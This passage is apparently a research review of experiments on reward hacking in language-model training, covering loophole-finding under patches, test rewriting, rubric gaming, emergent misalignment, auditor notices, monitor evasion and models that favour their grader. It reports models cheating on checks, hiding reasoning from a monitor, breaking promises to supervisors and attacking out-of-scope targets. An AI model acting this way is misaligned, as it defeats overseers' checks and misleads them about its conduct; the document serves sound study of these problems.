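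1. The model read the rules, the scoring system and all the patches so far, and proposed several plans.
2. A second language model worked out what actions each plan involved and what would result, and gave the plan a score.
3. Plans that broke a patch earned nothing. The others earned more the higher they ranked, with a bonus for beating the best score so far.
4. The system wrote a patch against each successful exploit and added it to the rules.

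Nobody told the model to look for loopholes, but after ten rounds on the real regulations, its plans had covered 61 percent of the loopholes that the removed amendments closed. The same model covered 43 percent when given the patches but no training.

They then extended training to 100 rounds on five of the real regulations. New exploits appeared throughout, totaling 12 to 65 per regulation. Later plans often kept an old mechanism and adjusted it to the wording of the latest patch, as the argument about the nearest unblocked strategy predicts. The totals therefore overstate how many different ideas the model had.

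The study had no training run without patches, so it doesn't establish that each patch caused the model to move to the next exploit. Liu and colleagues did sample many plans from the untrained model without showing it any patches, and those plans covered 54 percent of the known loopholes. So the model could already reach most of what it found under patching. Training without patches would probably have concentrated on whichever exploit scored best. In that case, the patches did cause a shift to other exploits, but confirming this would require a control run. The bonus for beating the record also rewarded novelty directly.

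Patching may still have done some good. For two of the five regulations, the best score came in the first two rounds, and for the other three it came by about the halfway point. If the score reflects harm, the later exploits were less harmful than the early ones. By the last round, the pass rate was zero for four of the five regulations, presumably because no plan complied with every patch.

Liu and colleagues also varied the penalties, up to 20 times their normal size. Larger penalties delayed the first successful exploit but hardly changed how many known loopholes the model eventually found. This is weaker evidence against fines than it seems, because the researchers multiplied only the points deducted for bad outcomes, such as a suspended account. A plan that exploited a loophole without causing such an outcome lost no points at any multiplier.

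Other changes to the training had little effect. On three regulations, the model normally found 70 percent of the known loopholes. It found 67 to 73 percent when penalized for drifting from the starting model. When its sampling was made much less random, it found 57 percent because it tried a narrower range of plans.

All of the consequences in this study were simulated. Human checkers accepted about 90 percent of the simulator's readings of which actions a plan involved, and the model that matched plans to known loopholes agreed with human judgment on 93 of 100 cases. But a real regulator can also refuse permission, reinterpret a rule or investigate a firm that seems to be abusing it, and the trained model never had to carry out its plans. The study provides evidence that training leads models to find gaps in written rules, but little evidence of how much damage those gaps would cause.

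### A penalty that covered both known exploits

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) is the contrary case. It uses a task built from an arithmetic game, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model returns two files, one with its answer and one with the test. It can cheat by rewriting the test so that anything passes, or by changing the target to a number it can reach. Because the original problem is simple arithmetic, the researchers could check every answer exactly.

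The researchers first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 15,600 worked solutions from a stronger model, 1.2 percent of which involved cheating. Reinforcement learning then raised the model's rate of cheating to 96 percent. In further runs, they deducted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward of 1 whenever the model cheated. Cheating fell below 20 percent, and the share of problems the model really solved recovered and kept improving, with larger penalties working better.

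Even with the largest penalty, cheating earned 0.25 and an honest failure earned nothing, so the model still had an incentive to cheat on problems it could not solve. The penalty suppressed cheating because honest solutions earned more wherever the model could find them. Written bans in the prompt also suppressed cheating but did more damage than the penalty, and with the stricter wording the model stopped solving problems altogether.

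The good result depended on complete coverage. Khalifa and colleagues point out that a wrong answer can pass in this task only if the model has altered a file, and their detector compared both files with the originals. Rewriting the test and changing the target therefore carried the same penalty. The model had no unpenalised way to cheat, so displacement within the task was impossible, and the experiment can't show whether partial checks would cause it.

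The same task could provide a proper experiment. The 7-billion-parameter model almost always rewrote the test, while a smaller model, trained without the worked solutions, always changed the target. If developers penalised only changes to the test, the larger model could still easily cheat by changing the target, though it had done so in only about 0.04 percent of its cheating responses. With 32 problems per step and eight attempts at each, that is roughly one every dozen steps. Khalifa and colleagues did not test whether training would amplify such a rare trick before honest solutions took over, so this remains an open question.

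They did look for cheating on two standard sets of programming problems not used in training, where models cheated mainly by copying the expected answers from the visible tests into their programs. Without a penalty in the arithmetic game, 38 percent of passing solutions on the first set and 14 percent on the second involved cheating. With the largest penalty, the figures were 15 and 3 percent. No penalty had applied to this kind of cheating, so the fall is a diffusion of benefits, and the comparison between penalised and unpenalised runs makes it unusually direct evidence. The penalty may have prevented a habit from forming more than it corrected one, because the unpenalised model had practised cheating on thousands of problems. The original model cheated in 3 percent of its passing solutions on the first set, a fifth of the rate after the largest penalty.

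### Replacing a weak verifier

Developers can also close a gap by replacing the verifier. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, did this with logic puzzles about trains. The model is told which trains go east and which go west, and should state a rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". A verifier that checks only the labels also accepts a list naming every eastbound train, which contains no rule. The stricter verifier renames the trains and cars before it checks, so the list fails but a real rule still works.

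Two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model received the same training except for the verifier. With the label check, the score on labels and the score under renaming stayed together until about step 250. The label score then kept climbing while the renaming score stalled, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the stricter check, the gap stayed near zero.

This is strong evidence that an incomplete check can cause reward hacking, although each condition had only one run. It is not evidence about displacement, because Helff and colleagues measured only the shortcut that their stricter check forbids. The renaming would not catch a model that described each eastbound train by all its features, for example "a red car, then a short blue one", and joined the descriptions with "or". The result would give the right labels under any names but still be a list. If the stricter check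 had pushed the model towards such lists, the measured gap would have stayed at zero.

Closing a gap does not always change much. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming tasks, one with about three tests per task and the other with about 105. The weaker tests rewarded wrong programs and inflated the training score by about 8 points. But after 400 steps, the two versions differed by only 0.2 points on new tasks. Zhang had registered the design in advance, and the results ruled out a difference of more than 0.75 points with 95 percent confidence.

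Wrong programs that passed the tests were as common at the start of training as later. They looked like honest mistakes, and the untrained model already made them. Zhang concludes that the weak tests let existing errors through but did not teach the model to exploit the tests. If so, the stronger tests had no exploit to displace. Lu and colleagues, by contrast, saw cheating spread when a model trained on a few sample inputs, so the number of tests alone does not determine the result.

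### Graded and ungraded qualities

For questions without a checkable answer, developers increasingly use rubrics, which list criteria for a good response to a particular question. A language model judges which criteria a response meets, and the reward is usually the weighted sum of the criteria met. Researchers can compare the qualities on the list with those it omits, much as in the tests for schools and hospitals.

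Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this comparison for medical and scientific questions. Even when they trained with an accurate judge, the result depended on whether the evaluators used the rubric. On medical questions, the evaluators, three leading models, preferred the trained model's answers 86 percent of the time with the rubric and the untrained model's 78 percent of the time without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

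The rubrics' contents may explain this. About 90 percent of their weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9 percent depended on correctness or on avoiding something undesirable. Listing every way an answer could mislead is harder than listing what it should mention. Mahmoud and colleagues call this link correlational. They ran each configuration once and did not try a rubric with more weight on correctness.

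*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a more controlled experiment that changed only how the criteria were combined. The researchers scored a 4-billion-parameter model on rubric criteria of the kind used in training, and on separate criteria, written by physicians, for whether the response made the right decision for the patient. The figures are averages of three runs, except in the first row.

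| Reward in training | Rubric criteria | Physicians' held-out criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a ban | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When the reward is a weighted sum, easy points can make up for a missed decision. Before training, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers and recorded how the reward changed. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by 0.9 points, while naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised it by 7.3. After training, the model's answer to "My baby has a fever" was almost 11,000 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that question.

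This is closer to displacement than anything in the audit experiments. Failures on the graded kind of criteria fell by 5.5 points and failures on the physicians' criteria rose by 28.1, which would be a displacement ratio of about 5. The two sets measure different things on different scales, so the ratio is only a sign that the loss was large. It also compares the trained model with the untrained one, and some other reward might have made the answers worse too. But the lower rows of the table are proper controls, and they show that the way of adding up the points caused part of the loss and that shortening the answers did not recover it. Changing the sum to groups improved scores on both sets of criteria.

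The effect also varied by subject. With the weighted sum, the held-out score fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers do not know why writing improved. Its graded and ungraded qualities may be what Holmstrom and Milgrom call complements, as reading and science seemed to be in Florida schools. Language models produced all of these scores, and in science two judges disagreed about whether training had made the answers better or worse overall.

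*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out criteria at random during training, which resembles a random audit. If every criterion has the same weight and the same chance of being left out, the average reward for a response stays the same, so any benefit must come from the random variation. The paper proposes measuring success by the gap between the training judge's scores and a stronger judge's scores on the same rubric. This would detect criteria that the training judge wrongly marks as met, but not harm to qualities outside the rubric.

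Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge to study how easily models find and exploit them. Their setup would suit a direct test of displacement, in which researchers plant two biases, remove one, and compare how often the model exploits the other.

### Larger models and longer training

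The models in most of these experiments are far smaller than those that leading companies train, and the evidence on how size affects the results is mixed. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical training with a weak judge on models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. At all three sizes, about 39 percent of the newly credited criteria were rejected by every stronger judge, and that share rose by about 25 points during training. Liu and colleagues repeated their patching experiment on four other models, which found 46 to 52 percent of the known loopholes, with no clear trend by size.

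Other results suggest that greater capability can either reduce or increase shortcut use. In Helff and colleagues' tests of released models on 1,000 logic puzzles, GPT-5 used the naming shortcut 4 times and the much smaller GPT-5 nano used it 368 times. But GPT-5 mini used it more when it reasoned for longer, from never at low effort to more than 80 times at high effort. A 32-billion-parameter version of the open model Olmo 3 never used it, while its successor, which had longer reinforcement learning, used it 13 times.

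Longer training can therefore produce exploits that a short experiment misses, although Zhang found no growth in rewarded errors after doubling the number of steps. The experiments on audits and penalties offer little basis for extrapolation. Wang and colleagues tested audits on one 1.7-billion-parameter model, and Khalifa and colleagues tested penalties on one 7-billion-parameter model. A more capable model might find more ways around a partial check or more easily infer the rule behind it.

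## Training experiments on whether correction spreads to unchecked conduct

If a model learns the rule behind a check, penalising one violation should also reduce others that nobody checks. This would be the counterpart of diffusion of benefits in policing, but misconduct can generalise too. Researchers have mostly studied generalisation by rewarding a bad behaviour and recording which others become more common. Fewer have trained a model to behave better and measured what else improved.

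### Why one update changes other conduct

Because a model's responses share parameters, a penalty on one kind of task is likely to change conduct on others, for better or worse. Suppose a model's log-odds of cheating are $a+c$ on coding tasks and $b+c$ on spreadsheet tasks. All three parameters start at zero, so the model cheats half the time on both. Training then penalizes cheating only on coding tasks. Since $a$ and $c$ affect cheating on those tasks equally, training lowers both by the same amount. When each reaches −1, the model cheats on 12 percent of coding tasks and 27 percent of spreadsheet tasks. The displacement ratio is −23/38, or about −0.6, which is a diffusion of benefits. If the log-odds for spreadsheets were $b-c$ instead, cheating there would rise to 73 percent and the ratio would be about +0.6.

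*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* gives an exact formula for them. Let $s$ be the amount of some trait in a response, $T$ the average of $s$ over the model's responses, and $\omega$ the factor by which an update multiplies a response's probability. If each response keeps its score, then

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Biologists use this formula, the Price equation, to describe how selection changes a trait's average in a population. Because it uses the actual changes in probability and not the reward, it also covers prompts that never appeared in training. But it can only account for an update that has already happened, and forecasting a whole training run would require further assumptions.

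The paper tested the formula on a half-billion-parameter model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included an answer that another person had supposedly suggested, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. When they were right 25 percent of the time or less, which is no better than guessing among four options, wrong suggestions had almost no effect by the end. Deference spread where it helped the model find correct answers, even though nobody rewarded deference itself. The formula matched the measured change to within about three percentage points.

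### Rewarded violations that bring others with them

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) summarises two well-known experiments on companies' own models. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues trained models on reward hacks that were easy to discover. The models then moved on to more serious hacks that they had not been trained on, such as tampering with their own reward, and standard safety training did not prevent this.

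In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported a similar spread in the kind of environments a company uses to train its products. Models that learned to hack rewards there also behaved worse on safety tests and in realistic tasks they carried out on their own. Several remedies worked, including more varied safety training and "inoculation prompting", in which the training prompt explicitly asks for the unwanted behaviour.

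Asking for a hack in the prompt limits the damage, according to the technique's inventors, because the request makes the behaviour less surprising and so training changes the model less. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) cites this explanation. A model that hacks on request is also following instructions, whereas one that hacks unprompted is breaking them. On this reading, what spreads depends on what an act means in its context as well as on the act itself.

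In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model. They trained GPT-4o to imitate 6,000 wrong answers from a single field, such as car maintenance, and then asked it 44 unrelated questions. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice from the same fields had no such effect.

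Reinforcement learning produced the same result. When a grader rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers in one field, the model became more malicious elsewhere. A reward of one number per response can't describe a malicious character, so the researchers suspect that training amplified something the model already contained.

To find it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into separate components, about 2.1 million here. They compared GPT-4o before and after training on wrong answers and picked out the components whose activity had risen. One of these, which they named the "toxic persona", normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model gave malicious answers. When they weakened it in the retrained models, malicious answers became rarer. This is better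 evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the component themselves. Other components were also involved, and different training data activated different mixtures.

The same study also tested a more realistic violation, cheating on real coding problems. Models that learned to cheat scored zero on the main test of malicious answers, but they deceived, made up facts and sabotaged oversight more often. The main test alone would not have detected this spread. The broadest spread came from training on artificial data in which every answer was wrong, while cheating on real tasks led mostly to other kinds of dishonesty.

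### Corrections that spread

A correction can also spread. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues took a model that had become malicious after training on insecure code and trained it for 35 more steps, with four good examples in each. Malicious answers fell to 0.1 percent when the examples were secure code, and to 0.5 percent when they were correct health advice, which has nothing to do with programming.

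The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. The correction had spread more completely to general malice than to the original fault. The researchers also warn against assuming that so little training would fix other kinds of misconduct. They were reversing a brief, recent change to a model that had previously behaved well.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, also from OpenAI. They wrote realistic conversations in 12 fields, such as law and engineering, that called for 15 good traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction. In one, a user asks whether a medical trial the model cited earlier really exists, and a good answer withdraws the claim. These conversations replaced 5 percent of one model's ordinary reinforcement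 learning data, while a second model trained for just as long on ordinary data alone.

The first model did better on 44 of 53 independently built tests, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the decline was statistically significant on three.

Two of the tests came from 2025 work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. The work was on training models against scheming, which means pursuing a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate. The first model did better on both tests, including one that measures deception in tool use, although none of the added conversations trained good conduct in tool use.

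The 15 traits overlap with what many of the tests measure, so some of this improvement may not have spread very far. A third model provides a stricter test because its extra 5 percent consisted only of health conversations. It still improved on 17 tests outside health, including tests of reward hacking in code and of deception in the model's reasoning.

This is the strongest evidence that good conduct can spread in a training process close to the one a company uses. But Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded good behaviour rather than penalising a particular violation. In the earlier three-response example, penalising the checked violation made the unchecked one more common, whereas a higher reward for honest work would make both less common. So the success of rewards for honesty is only indirect evidence about penalties for cheating.

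### Side effects in the wrong direction

Hunter and colleagues used training or prompts to strengthen each of 24 traits, one at a time, in three models and measured the side effects on the others. The traits included cooperation, sycophancy and power-seeking. The other traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the targeted one (median ratio 0.27). This ratio ignores direction, so it counts both spread and its opposite and is not comparable to a displacement ratio.

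The training sometimes made other behavior worse. Models trained on examples of cooperation complied more often with requests to harm someone, by 0.84 standard deviations on the study's scale. They also became more punitive and less caring towards the user. This is the opposite of the pattern in humans, where people who cooperate more tend to be kinder. Perhaps the examples taught the models to go along with requests, including harmful ones, but the study did not test this.

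Most of these runs strengthened a trait, whereas a check is supposed to weaken one. The team trained only seven traits downwards. Side effects in those runs were about as large relative to the main effect as in the upward runs, but the models learned by imitating example answers and received no penalties. A trait's side effects under imitation correlated only moderately (0.42) with its side effects under reinforcement learning, so experiments on imitation may be a poor guide to the effects of penalties.

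Some side effects have nothing to do with the trait being trained. The team also trained the models on data meant to change nothing in particular, and the models' traits still shifted. One model moved back towards its state before assistant training, refusing fewer harmful requests and showing less concern for the user. If a developer penalises test edits and the model then lies more, the penalty may have displaced the cheating into lies, or any further training might have had that effect. To tell these apart, the developer needs a control model given an equal amount of unrelated training, as in the OpenAI experiment.

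Side effects are also hard to foresee. The best forecast of a model's side effects came from running the same training on other models, with a correlation of 0.71 for imitation. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, which could read the tests but not the results, reached only about 0.35. A developer would probably learn more about a penalty's side effects from a trial run on another model than from reasoning. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of model, method and trait only once, so some of the individual effects may be due to chance.

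Developers sometimes try a different kind of correction, deleting the training examples that show an unwanted trait. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports that this often works surprisingly badly. The traits studied included confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived scenario. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed these traits, but deleting the prompts and answers did not. The remaining answers must have passed the traits on in some less obvious way, which the researchers could not identify.

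### How two behaviours become linked

Models may learn which behaviours belong together from ordinary text. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Behavioral Couplings* by training models on documents about fictitious characters, each given two unrelated habits. One character, Ducky, explained science like a playful rubber duck and discouraged people from having friends. Training on the documents about Ducky did not change how the models behaved. When the researchers then trained the models only to explain science in Ducky's style, the models also began urging users to let their friendships fade.

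Across three characters and two models, the second habit appeared in 23 to 93 percent of responses. It never appeared in models given the same style training without the documents. After training on a similar but different habit, it appeared in at most 10 percent of responses, so further training in general was not the cause. When one set of documents linked habits A and B and another linked B and C, training on A also produced C.

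People often write about cheating as something dishonest people do, and dishonest people also lie. If models have absorbed that association, training them to cheat should make them lie more, much as training on the real coding tasks did. Whether suppressing one habit would also weaken the other is a separate question, which Hahm and colleagues did not test. They strengthened one habit and saw the other appear. They did prevent the second habit by training directly against it, but a developer can do that only after identifying the habit.

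### Safety training under a new reward

A correction is also of little use if later training undoes it. Eshuijs and colleagues tested whether this happens in 11 small chat models already trained to avoid harm. The models talked to simulated users and earned reward for satisfying them. Half the users wanted encouragement for something that would hurt them, or agreement with their politics. The researchers then measured how much worse the models treated these users than the rest.

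When the model acted as a therapist, larger models did less harm (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm, where −1 would be a perfect reverse ordering). In a general advice setting and a political one, larger models did more harm, with correlations of +0.81 and +0.72. The researchers then changed the advice setting step by step, telling the model it was a therapist, stating the users' weaknesses openly and removing hints from the users' writing style. After the last step, the pattern resembled that of the therapy setting. Larger models seem to respond more strongly both to explicit reasons for caution and to subtle signs that a user wants flattery.

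Only the relationship with size reversed between settings. The researchers compared models with and without safety training only in the therapy setting. There, two base models with no chat or safety training became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while chat models the same size as the base models did little or no harm. This supports the idea that safety training protects against harm, although base models also lack everything else that a chat model learns.

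The protection probably arises because a safety-trained model rarely produces harmful responses, so reinforcement learning has few of them to strengthen. OpenAI's persona study is consistent with this explanation. Under reinforcement learning, versions of o3-mini without safety training became much more malicious than the ordinary version. But earlier safety training made no clear difference when GPT-4o imitated wrong answers supplied by the researchers.

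This protection can fail suddenly. One 4-billion-parameter model showed no extra harm for the first half of training, then became more harmful than the two smallest models in its family. In both the therapy and advice settings, models could also raise their reward honestly by asking users questions. Without a harmless way to please users, a model might have become harmful sooner.

### What decides between spread and displacement

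Correction should spread when it weakens something that several violations share, such as the toxic persona, and when honest work gets as much reward as the remaining violations. Displacement is more likely when a violation depends only on what is currently rewarded. A model that had learned to seek reward by any available means would resemble Becker's offender, whose motive is unchanged by the penalty.

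Researchers are studying when training produces such a model. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* finds the same tendency in a toy model, where reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if the training is varied enough. More varied training could therefore help honest habits spread, as in the OpenAI experiment, but could also favour the kind of model most likely to shift from one violation to another.

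Evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that reinforcement learning made a model more inclined to please its grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

The experiments on spread are also limited because they mostly measure other misconduct in separate tests, where it earns no reward. Displacement concerns a violation that is still rewarded in training while another is penalised. Even in the closest comparison so far, the arithmetic game of Khalifa and colleagues, the model had no unpenalised way to cheat.

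The missing experiment would train two copies of a model and penalise one of two known hacks in only one copy. It would count how often each copy uses the other hack during training, and test both for dishonesty elsewhere. Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can hide a violation without ending it, so the experiment should count hacks from the models' actions.

Such an experiment could find both displacement and the spread of correction. The penalised copy might use the second hack more often in training and still be more honest in other tests. It might instead become less honest everywhere, because it would be practising a rewarded violation, which is what made misconduct spread in the reward hacking experiments.

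## Behavioural tests of trained models that are told about a check

A training update works whether or not the model has information about the check, because it makes high-scoring responses more likely. Deterrence, by contrast, depends on expectations. Drivers who have never paid a fine may still keep to the speed limit because they expect a fine if they speed.

Researchers test whether expectations affect models too by changing only the information a trained model is given, for example by adding a line about an auditor to its instructions. The line does not change the model's parameters, so a training update cannot explain any drop in cheating. Saying that a model "believes" something here means only that its behaviour varies with such information.

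### Coding tasks that honest work cannot pass

Cheating is easiest to count on tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. For *ImpossibleBench*, Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini took existing coding problems and made the tests contradict the written specification. In some tasks they changed one expected answer, for example from 2 to 3. In others they kept the original test and added a second one with a different expected answer for the same input. A program that follows the specification must fail, so the share of tasks a model passes is its cheating rate.

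The models' cheating rates depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. Every version told the models not to modify the tests. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92 percent to 1 percent when the instructions also told it to stop and explain any flawed test. The rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from over 85 percent to 33 percent.

Zhong and colleagues also tried locking the test files. This was especially effective at reducing cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests. If it had switched completely to other ways of cheating, its cheating rate would have stayed the same, so displacement was at most partial. Other models could still write code that recognised the test inputs. Locking a file removes an option without threatening a penalty, so the result provides little evidence about deterrence.

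### A notice about a human auditor

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) used the same design to test criminology's prediction that people offend less when someone is watching. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the task's specification. In one task, the program had to recognise palindromes while ignoring case and punctuation, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". They instructed the model to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, and told it that the task would be accepted when all tests passed.

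In half the episodes, the instructions also warned that every file change "is logged and reviewed by a human auditor after the task". Ozer and Nti also varied the pressure on the model, using no pressure, a history of failure and criticism, or a threat of shutdown. Each model attempted each task once under every combination, which gave 60 episodes with the notice and 60 without. They counted an episode as cheating if the model edited the test file or if its program passed the contradictory test.

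They registered their predictions for five models in advance and added Gemini 3.6 Flash and Kimi K3 later.

| Model | Cheated without notice | Cheated with notice | Episodes with an edited test file (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% | 0 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% | 9 |
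| Gemini 3.6 Flash (added later) | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (added later) | 95% | 43% | 0 |

The three registered models that cheated did so in 65 to 86 percent of episodes, counting those with and without the notice. Across those three, the notice lowered the rate from 77 to 69 percent. In the registered analysis, it multiplied the odds of cheating by 0.60 (95 percent interval 0.35 to 1.02). The interval includes 1, so the result narrowly missed significance even before Ozer and Nti corrected for testing four hypotheses, and the corrected p-value was 0.093. The study therefore did not confirm that the notice deters cheating in general.

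The effect of the notice varied widely between models. Kimi K3 cheated in 57 of 60 episodes without the notice and in 26 of 60 with it, and GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated less. Neither drop is likely to be due to chance, but Ozer and Nti had not planned to compare individual models, so these results need repeating. Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini responded little or not at all.

The experiment cannot measure displacement, because the notice covered every file change and therefore every method of cheating. A notice that mentioned only the test file could show whether models switch from editing that file to rewriting their own programs. Few of these models would suit such a test, since only Qwen and DeepSeek ever edited the test file, and both ignored the auditor.

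### Why a notice may not deter

The notice did affect Qwen's and DeepSeek's reasoning. Ozer and Nti had two language models read the reasoning behind every cheating episode. With the notice, the share of cheating episodes in which the model considered whether someone would notice rose from 18 to 53 percent for DeepSeek and from 17 to 62 percent for Qwen. In one episode, Qwen edited the test file after reasoning that a human auditor "should understand that the fix was necessary".

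One explanation is that the notice raised the apparent chance of detection without mentioning a penalty. In Becker's theory, detection deters only if it leads to a penalty. Ozer and Nti did not vary the consequences, so they could not test this explanation.

The models' stated motives did not predict which of them the notice would affect. In a separate set of hypothetical dilemmas, Ozer and Nti asked the models to imagine having human impulses. GPT-5.6 Sol based 88 of its 100 refusals to take a shortcut on moral reasons and none on fear of the consequences. Qwen cited getting caught or losing standing in 36 refusals, and DeepSeek did so in 17. Yet of these three models, only GPT-5.6 Sol responded to the auditor.

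Ozer and Nti also tested a much simpler intervention. They replaced the auditor with a sentence saying that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test, and that the model should leave such a test failing and explain the conflict. With that sentence, none of the seven models cheated in 280 episodes. In the matching episodes without it, the five models that cheated did so 88 percent of the time.

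Much of the original cheating therefore came from how the models resolved unclear instructions. The task required both a faithful program and a full set of passes, with no indication of which mattered more. A model that chose the passes was arguably meeting the stated acceptance condition. But the models recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 97 percent of cheating episodes, and explained it clearly in their reports in only 30 percent. Kimi K3 explained it in 84 percent of its cheating episodes and Gemini in none, so breaking the specification and hiding it are separate problems.

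The auditor notice may also have worked as a clarification instead of a threat. A model that tries to follow instructions could infer from a line about reviewing edits that the operator cares about the rules, and comply without expecting any penalty. To separate the two explanations, researchers could state the priority clearly in every episode and vary only the chance of detection and the penalty for being caught. They would need harder tasks, because there was no cheating here when the rule was clear.

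Clear rules do not always eliminate violations. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled it out.

Telling a model about a check can also make its violations harder to find. In one of OpenAI's tests, telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning could lead it to write disproportionately little reasoning, which sometimes let it escape detection. This is closer to falsifying a record than to displacement, since the same violation may continue undetected. A researcher who relied on that monitor would see fewer violations and might conclude that the check had deterred them.

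### Teaching a model what its grader rewards

Another weakness of a notice in the prompt is that a capable model may recognise it as part of a test and act as it thinks the tester wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by training models on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what different people and systems prefer. The documents did not show any AI model acting on those preferences, so the trained models had no behaviour to copy.

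The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, began with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They trained two copies of each model. One learned that the automatic grader rewards single quotes and that users prefer double, and the other learned the reverse. If the first copy then uses single quotes and the second uses double, both are following the grader. The grader's and users' preferences had to conflict because, in early trials with only one preference, models assumed that everyone else wanted the same thing. A change in style could then have been an attempt to please either the grader or the users.

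If $R_1$ is the share of programs with single quotes when the grader prefers them, and $R_2$ the share when the grader prefers double quotes, the measure is

$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive value means that the model's behaviour favours the grader. Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on models they had trained to please either the grader, the user or the company's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please, although the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

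They then applied it to four versions of o3 saved at successive stages of one reinforcement learning run, which had included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Choices between two parties other than the grader changed much less, so later versions were probably not just better at absorbing documents. The increase was clear on short programming tasks but mixed on some others, and it did not appear in the repeat of the test on Olmo 3.

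The same method worked on honesty. In one task, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the job only by breaking the promise. The figures give the share of runs in which it did so:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

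In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader wanted. The late version kept its promise mostly when it had learned that the grader wanted honesty, and broke it when it had learned that only OpenAI's leadership did. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

This is better evidence than the auditor notice for deterrence through belief, because otherwise matched copies behaved very differently when given opposite beliefs about the grader. It also suggests that longer training can make a model more like Becker's offender. Such a model might behave well wherever it expects a check, and would have reason to shift its violations to where it expects none. Højmark and colleagues did not observe that shift, because they did not give the model a choice between a checked violation and an unchecked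 one.

Learning to cheat on tests also made the models more responsive to the grader's apparent preferences, even on a choice of coding style as trivial as how a program builds a list. On that choice, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version trained to hack rewards. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose by much less, from 2 to 15 points.

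### When models recognise a test

Models often work out that they are being tested even when nobody tells them, and *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure how reliably they do so. If a model behaves better in tests, developers will underestimate how often it misbehaves in ordinary use.

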